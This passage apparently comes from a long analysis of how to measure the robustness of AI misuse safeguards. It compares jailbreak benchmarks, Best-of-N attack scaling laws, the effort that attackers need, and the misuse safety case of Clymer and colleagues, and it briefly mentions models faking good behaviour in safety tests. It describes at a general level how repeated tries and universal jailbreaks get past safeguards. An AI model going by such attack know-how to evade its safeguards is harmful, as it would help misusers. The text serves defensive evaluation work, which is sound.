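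The MLCommons benchmark rates a whole system by its Resilience Gap, the drop in the share of safe answers under jailbreak attack. For version 0.5, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) also grades each system's safety with and without attack on the same five-step scale.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports results for 11 public jailbreak techniques, tested on eight open-weight systems with 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent on plain prompts to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average gives each system equal weight, the five larger ones had an average gap of about zero.

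Three of those larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The gap between results with and without an attack can also be small because a system already answers many harmful requests without a jailbreak, which leaves fewer refusals for an attack to overcome.

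The automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. FAR.AI's graders mostly erred the other way, missing real successes, so unsafe rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the unsafe rates for ordinary answers and answers to jailbreaks. Taking this difference removes some of the judges' error, but only if they are equally wrong about both kinds of answer.

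Like JEF, the benchmark doesn't measure effort. It uses a fixed set of known techniques, one message at a time, and no attacker adapts to the replies. The table compares what each method rates.

| Method | What it rates | Attacker's effort | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | A product, by its easiest known attack | Five factors | Only in the choice of what counts as a break |
| CJS | One jailbreak, for hacking | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, breadth |
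| JEF | One technique across vendors and models | Not included | Reach and quality of answers |
| AIVSS | One weakness in an AI system | Exploitability factors | Severity assessment |
| MLCommons benchmark | One system against a fixed set of attacks | Not included | Share of unsafe answers |

### How far raters agree

A severity score is only useful for comparison if different people would give roughly the same score to the same jailbreak. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study contains a small test of this for older scales. Before scoring the 56 attacks, they had their AI raters score nine known software flaws and compared the results with published ratings. Counting the entries one by one gives this picture:

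| Scale | Entries that matched | Flaws on which every entry matched |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 66 of 68 | 7 of 9 |
| SSVC | 27 of 36 | 1 of 9 |

They considered the two sets of ratings closely aligned and attributed the differences mainly to the time that had passed since the original ratings. That could explain why two flaws seemed less actively exploited than before, but it is less convincing for the three cases in which the published rating was total control for the attacker and the AI raters chose only partial control.

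The near-perfect match on CVSS may also be misleading. CVSS ratings of well-known flaws are widely available online, so the AI systems may have memorized them. They could not do this for a new jailbreak with no published rating. The test also covered only nine flaws, and it compared AI raters with published ratings, which may not show how much two human experts would differ.

As one would expect, the CVSS entries got the most agreement in this test. They mostly describe technical facts, such as whether an attack works over a network, while SSVC entries require more judgement about consequences. But the CVSS entries did little to separate attacks on language models in the main study. Scales with broader questions may separate jailbreaks better and get less agreement.

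The SSVC figure is the more relevant one because CJS raters have to use a lot of judgement. Suppose two raters agree on each CJS axis three times out of four and otherwise differ by one point in either direction, independently on each axis. They will give the same four scores in about 32 per cent of cases, and their differences will cancel out in about another 11 per cent, so their totals will match about 42 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining cases will still fall within the same level. But a one-level disagreement is large, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last.

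Raters seem to agree more easily on simpler questions. The human raters in the MLCommons project agreed more than the researchers had expected, but they only had to judge whether an answer was unsafe. A CJS rater has to judge how much an answer would help an attacker who already has other tools, which requires knowledge of both hacking and the current market in AI models.

Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum could measure rater agreement by giving the same twenty jailbreak reports to several raters, including some from outside the developer, and publishing how often their levels matched. Until someone does, a one-level difference between two jailbreaks is weak evidence that one is worse, unless the same people rated both. CVSS users already publish the individual entries next to the score, and CJS raters could do the same to show whether two ratings differ on harm or on effort.

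## Whether attacker effort can replace a failure probability

People who run a safeguard usually want to know how often it will fail, which safety engineers express as a probability. An attack potential score measures how much work the easiest known attack takes, and it is not obvious that this can replace a failure probability.

### Probability of failure on demand

Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. The classic example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which acts only when a dangerous condition arises. Engineers call that condition a demand. If the system fails once in 1,000 demands, its probability of failure on demand is 0.001.

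Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, explain why engineers prefer a probability of failure per demand to a count of failures per year. The number of demands depends on the rest of the plant, so it shouldn't affect how they rate the shutdown system. If two plants have the same system, and it fails about once in 1,000 demands, the one with a demand every two years would expect a failed shutdown about once in 2,000 years, and the one with a demand every 20 years about once in 20,000. Engineers keep the failure probability separate from the demand rate and multiply the two when they want the risk.

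Failure probability works as a measure because the demands on the system arise by chance. The sensor readings from a broken pump don't depend on which readings the shutdown system handles badly, and a successful shutdown doesn't cause another breakdown. Engineers can therefore test the system on simulated demands that resemble real ones and expect about the same failure rate in service.

A failure probability suits some demands on AI safeguards. Millions of people with no bad intentions use a chatbot, and a few of their questions will happen to touch on something dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to estimate how often rare failures will occur once a model handles far more requests. It assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users. But attackers choose their requests based on how the safeguard responds,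 so their future requests won't resemble the past ones.

### What repeated tries do to a rate

Even if a safeguard fails on only one try in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and it reaches 95 per cent after about 30,000. A script that sends a request every ten seconds makes 10,000 tries in 28 hours.

Real tries are not independent, mainly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose two safeguards both fail on one try in 10,000 on average. With the first, every request has that chance of getting through. With the second, one request in a hundred gets through on 1 per cent of tries and the other 99 never do. An attacker who makes 10,000 tries at every request gets answers to 63 per cent of them from the first safeguard and 1 per cent from the second, even though the average failure rate per try is the same.

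Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to start with the ideas they think most likely to work for the effort, so the chance of success would fall as they go on. They also expected attackers to learn from failures, which would raise it. If the two effects cancel out, the exponential model of break times is a fair approximation, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data to show whether this happens.

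### How success grows with attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), reported the first widely cited measurements for language models. They used an automated attack that keeps trying until something works, on 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack got answers to 41 per cent within 100 tries and 78 per cent within 10,000. These figures include partial answers, so a stricter standard would lower them.

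The success rate grew much more slowly than it would have if all the requests had been equally hard, in which case 41 per cent after 100 tries would have become 99.5 per cent after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tries grows tenfold. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

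*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law using the same data. For any single request, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. The average over all requests falls more slowly because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each try. If nine requests succeed on one try in ten and a tenth succeeds on one in 10,000, an attacker will almost certainly succeed on the first nine within 100 tries each, then make hardly any progress for thousands more. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law because every request succeeded within the test, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

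Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. Their formula for large numbers of tries can be written as

share still blocked after *N* tries ≈ share still blocked after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α depends on how the difficulty varies between requests. With 100 tries per request they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. Applied to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures, the formula gives an α of about 0.21, because the share still blocked fell from 59 per cent after 100 tries to 22 per cent after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries then leaves about 61 per cent of the blocked requests still blocked, and after 100,000 tries about 13 per cent would remain.

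That last step may be too optimistic. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and finds that the exponent α changes as the number of tries grows. In his model it rises, so a defender who extrapolates with a fixed α would overestimate how many requests stay blocked. He tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and his model doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

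Adaptive attacks on newer models also gain fewer successes from later attempts. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* succeeded on 14 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 within five queries and on 31 per cent within 40. If all the requests had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on 70 per cent within 40. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which each success came. One attack that refines its prompts in steps had 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step, and 670 against Fable 5.1, 364 of them at the first step. Littlewood and colleagues had expected this falling success rate from attackers who try their best ideas first.

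Since the curves have different shapes, the ranking of attacks after one try can reverse after a hundred. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on the first try was ahead after 15 tries. *Fair ASR* (2026) also found that the ranking of attacks changes considerably with the number of queries allowed.

Safeguards can change places too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two of them on the small open model Gemma 2 9B, with 100 harmful requests and 100 tries at each:

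| Safeguard | Single tries stopped | Requests lost if every try were an equal, independent chance | Requests actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the request before answering | 99.8% | 18 | 12 |
| A separate classifier screens the request | 95.6% | 99 | 10 |

In single attempts, the first safeguard lets through 22 times less than the second, but the two are about equal against a persistent attacker. Zhang and colleagues explain that the first safeguard decides anew, partly at random, on each request, so asking again can change the result. They recommend screening with a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same input, though they did not measure how much delay this adds or how many harmless requests it blocks.

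### The case for effort

As supporters of effort ratings point out, a single-try failure rate is a poor measure of a safeguard against attackers because attackers don't choose their methods at random. The software company itemis explains in its guide *Attack Feasibility* that they choose the path that takes the least effort. A rate averaged over many prompts includes paths a competent attacker would never take.

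Littlewood and colleagues started from reliability theory, which usually counts failures over time. Time doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. A chatbot with no successful jailbreaks in its first month may be strong or may just be new. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which they defined broadly to include money, elapsed time and the attacker's experience and ability. An attacker can also make this effort away from the target, for example by practising on another system. Their definition of effort is close to what the five factors in the Common Criteria table measure.

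The effort needed to breach a system is a property of that system, whereas a yearly breach count rises when more people attack, even if the safeguard stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues thought it more natural to describe a system by its ability to resist a stated amount of effort than to average over everything attackers might do.

### The case for keeping a probability

Effort alone isn't enough to estimate how much harm to expect. Suppose the easiest known attack on each of two chatbots scores 21. If ten people a year are able and willing to make that effort against one chatbot and a thousand against the other, the second will probably have far more breaches. The score doesn't account for how many people will try, and the table omits motivation, the factor that would come closest to measuring this.

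A probability is also more useful than an attack potential score for comparing safeguards. Suppose a company improves its account monitoring and halves the share of practised attackers who succeed within a week. The easiest successful attack may still take a practised attacker a week with the same tools, in which case the score doesn't change. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the monitoring hadn't helped.

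Anyone who wants to set a limit on expected harm, such as a company that promises to keep it below some level, needs a probability as well as a rating of attacker effort. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and by the damage, and a rating such as "Moderate" doesn't give the chance of success.

Whether an attack succeeds at a given effort depends partly on luck. In the PIN example in Annex B of the Common Criteria methodology, an attacker who gives up after a day has a 29 per cent chance of having found the PIN. A score has to treat that attack as either a success or a failure.

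*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success rate and effort into one score. A success on the first query counts in full, later successes count for less the more queries they took, and failures count as zero. The average is easy to compare, but an attack that gets half of the answers on the first query can have the same score as one that gets all of them after many more tries. Someone who expects patient attackers should worry more about the second attack, so it's better to report the rate and the effort separately.

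### A failure rate for each attacker level

The two measures fit together if the evaluator states a failure rate for a given amount of effort. Littlewood and colleagues wrote this as a function:

R(e) = P(E > e)

E is the effort that the next breach will take, and R(e) is the probability that the system is still unbroken after an attacker has spent effort e. R(e) is the security version of the reliability function, which gives the probability that a machine is still working after a given time.

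R(e) also avoids a problem with average break times. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might never succeed, however much effort they spend. If this is true of even a few attackers, the average effort to a breach is infinite and useless to the evaluator, but the chance of a breach within 40 hours is still well defined.

Effort has five dimensions in the Common Criteria, so stating the rate for a few attacker levels is easier than drawing a curve. The table below shows how such rates would be used, with invented numbers.

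| Attacker | Share who succeed | People who try in a year | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman, one hour, copies public prompts | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Practised person, one week | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Expert, two months, own search program | 60% | 10 | 6 |

An attack potential score would show only that a layman can succeed in an hour, and the product would fail the evaluation. The table shows where the breaches come from. Halving the laymen's success rate would prevent 50 breaches, and halving the experts' would prevent three. Each expert breach may do more damage, though, and the developer would have to weigh that separately.

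The rows depend on one another, however. With ten experts who each have a 60 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If that person posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can paste, the laymen's success rate rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent until the developer blocks it. If that takes eight days, there would be about 2,200 more breaches, assuming the laymen's attempts are spread evenly over the year. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some weaknesses let many breaches follow the first with little effort. A failure rate for people who search on their own should therefore be reported with the time the developer takes to patch a published jailbreak.

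The figures in the column for the number of people come from outside the test. Littlewood and colleagues left this number out because it is hard to find out and depends on the application. The developer of a hosted chatbot can estimate it from blocked requests and closed accounts, but the estimate misses people who succeed without being detected.

They also suggested starting with systems that need only modest security, because very secure ones produce too few breaches to study. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on measuring effort and reward that several of the same researchers then ran. Most chatbots would suit this kind of study because their safeguards break often enough to give usable data.

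### How biometric standards combine the two

Face and fingerprint recognition has the same problem, because people try to fool the sensors with photographs, masks and artificial fingers. The international standard for testing how well systems detect these fakes is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (latest edition 2023). Its main measure of security is a failure rate, the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine.

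Testers calculate the rate separately for each type of fake. The online guide *ISO/IEC 30107 Series* gives the example of a system that blocks every printed photo but misses half of the faces replayed on a screen. The tester has to report 0 per cent for the photos and 50 per cent for the replays. An average of 25 per cent would mislead, since an attacker who knows about the weakness will use a screen.

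Biometric testers can use attack potential to sort fakes. Slides from the US standards agency NIST rate fake fingerprints made of latex, glue and silicone on the five Common Criteria factors and list the error rates to report alongside. According to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide to the standard of that name, the standard has no levels, although companies often advertise them. The levels come from iBeta, a testing laboratory that orders its tests by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to make the fake. A tester can group the fakes this way and take the worst rate in each group to get a failure rate for each level of attacker.

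Common Criteria evaluations of these products use both measures. The guidance in ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO/IEC, 2020) sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for functional testing. Its vulnerability assessment includes penetration tests with variations on the fakes and a rating by attack potential. A product can therefore do well on the known fakes and still fail because a tester finds a better one.

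A jailbreak laboratory could adopt most of this approach. It could sort known jailbreaks by the effort they take to use, measure the success rate of each, and report the highest rate at each effort level alongside the results of people searching for new jailbreaks. The analogy doesn't hold for copying, which can move a jailbreak from the expert group to the layman group overnight.

### How the car standard turns points into feasibility

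ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard, derives risk from attack effort in another way. Engineers rate an attack's feasibility and impact, then look up the risk from the two ratings. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that the standard allows feasibility ratings based on attack potential, on part of the CVSS scale for software flaws, or only on how close the attacker has to get. In the attack potential version, 0 to 13 points mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The first band covers both Basic and Enhanced-Basic attacks, so the standard is even coarser than the Common Criteria for easy attacks, which include most published jailbreaks.

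*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) keeps the five original bands, ranks them from 5 for Basic to 1 for Beyond High, and treats a lower attack potential score as a higher likelihood of success. That is probably right, other things being equal. But a "high feasibility" rating could mean that nine attackers in ten succeed or only one in ten, and the risk calculation leaves out the number of attackers.

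Turning the points into a probability would also require agreement on the points, and published versions of the table score time differently. Suppose an attack takes an expert five months, with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. Expertise scores 6 in each of the following versions.

| Version of the table | Points for five months | Total | Feasibility in the car bands |
|---|---|---|---|
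| Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* | 4 | 10 | High |
| *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* | 10 | 16 | Medium |
| Breier and Hou | 17 | 23 | Low |

The standard gives these values only as examples, so a company may choose its own. But a customer who reads "low feasibility" needs to know which row the supplier used.

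Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether HEAVENS, an older car industry scheme that ignores elapsed time, could replace the attack potential table. They estimated elapsed time as half the sum of the other four factors and compared the two schemes on all 256 combinations of those factors. The schemes gave the same feasibility rating in 189 combinations, while HEAVENS gave a higher one in 55 and a lower one in 12. They found this very convincing. But because they calculated time from the other factors, the comparison left out attacks that need little skill but many months, and attacks that need an expert but only an afternoon, as jailbreaks often do.

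A rating can also go out of date without any change to the car, because a published method can raise an attack's feasibility from low to high. Breier and Hou calculate that publicly available knowledge can change the points for time and expertise by up to 16, more than the combined width of the medium and low bands.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

The most complete attempt to estimate an AI model's risk from attacker effort is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). It sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for an invented developer. The case concerns novices who try to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help, and it defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

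Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer plots each person's number of answered requests against the hours they have spent. Graders rate every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned, without actually banning them, and adds to their hours the time a banned person needs to get back in, which is measured in a separate test.

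The next step is to ask how many novices would put up with the extra time. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards change only p(t). If the unprotected model would bring a novice to a certain chance of success after a certain number of requests, the safeguarded model brings them to the same chance later, after they have also spent the time needed to unlock those requests. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any AI model, and the remainder is what the chatbot adds.

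In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices start a project every year. Those who finish succeed 1 per cent of the time, and each needs 180 answers from the model.

| Situation | Days to finish | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected model | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Each answer takes half a day to unlock | 150 | 10% | 0.10 |
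| One universal jailbreak takes five days to find | 65 | 45% | 0.45 |

Safeguards remove most of the added risk if attackers have to beat them again for each answer. If a single universal jailbreak beats them, they remove about a tenth of that risk, even when the jailbreak took several days of hard work. In this model, a chatbot whose easiest jailbreak takes an expert seven hours would have very little effect on risk if novices could do the same work.

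### Testing the safety case's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and concede that some are false. They think all six can be made conservative, so that the errors would overstate the risk, but this looks harder for some than for others.

The simulations use a fixed number of attempts per year, even after a new jailbreak is released. But news of a working jailbreak could easily attract people who would otherwise not have tried. The developer can enter a higher number to be safe, though there is little evidence for how much higher it should be.

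The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent of each other, which is false if novices share jailbreaks. This matters less than it seems, because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are linked. Sharing does make the results more uneven, with many quiet years and a few very bad ones. It also raises the average chance of success unless the red team's curves already include shared jailbreaks. The safety case addresses this by letting red-teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

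The model affects risk only through time. This doesn't fit a novice who is put off by an identity check or gives up after a week of refusals, and in those cases the mismatch probably overstates the risk. Leaving out money could be a bigger problem. FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models is within the novice's $30,000 budget, so a developer can't use that figure to rule out a novice who pays for the search.

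Novices are also assumed to ask for the same things in the same order as they would from an unprotected model, and to gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day. The daily limit supports the developer's promise to update its safeguards every 24 hours, since a novice who finds a jailbreak would get only a day's worth of answers before the update. Someone with a prepared list, though, would ask everything at once. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers take requests in any order, which covers the first assumption, but the daily limit depends on the threat experts being right about how the project would go.

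The remaining assumption is that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access, and this response time depends on attempts being long. In one simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month is enough. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and say that the argument is hard to make where a few requests could cause significant harm. This is true of a working attack on widely used software, so the safety case suits some biological threats better than hacking.

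It also covers only novices. The red-teamers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, which is a sensible precaution, but the resulting curves don't estimate the risk from experts, who may need fewer answers and get more from each. The argument that a model behaves the same in tests as in use rests partly on a May 2025 judgement that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that argument again for each new model.

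Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably most useful for showing which numbers are missing. An attack potential rating provides part of one of them, the effort needed to get past the safeguards. It does not measure how many people try, how long they persist or how much damage they could do.

### A model claim

A developer could publish a claim that states attacker effort and failure probability together, and let each reader supply the number of attackers. The following example is invented, and no standards body has endorsed the format.

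| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Chatbot version 4.1 in the web application, with the classifiers and account rules in force on 1 December 2026 |
| Behaviour | One jailbreak gets useful answers to at least three quarters of a fixed list of 40 biological requests, with at most five tries per request |
| Attacker level | A person practised in jailbreaking who works for 40 hours over a week with public information, ordinary equipment and fewer than ten accounts (8 points, Basic) |
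| Failure rate | At most 14% of such attackers succeed, with 95% confidence. Twenty people tried separately and none succeeded |
| Patch time | The developer blocked each of the last five published jailbreaks within ten days |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, classifiers or account rules change, or if a published jailbreak still works after ten days |

The 8 points are 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for a week of access. A reader who expects 200 attackers of this kind in a year can multiply that number by the failure rate to get at most 28 breaches from people working on their own. The failure rate doesn't cover people who copy a published jailbreak, so the claim includes the patch time and expires if the developer misses it.

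If one of the 20 people succeeded, the product would fail under the Common Criteria rules. Under this format, the developer would have to publish a higher rate, about 22 per cent, and a reader could still compare it with a competitor's. The three-month limit is arbitrary, and a service that changes every week might need a new test before the claim has been of much use.

Supporting a lower rate takes much more testing. To claim that at most 1 per cent of these attackers succeed, the developer would need 299 people to try and all fail. That would take about 12,000 hours, more than three times the effort in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. At higher levels, the main limit is the number of available testers. Five experts who each spent 320 hours without success would support a claim of at most 45 per cent, so a developer that wants to claim resistance to experts will usually have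 to publish a rate that looks poor or pay for much more testing.
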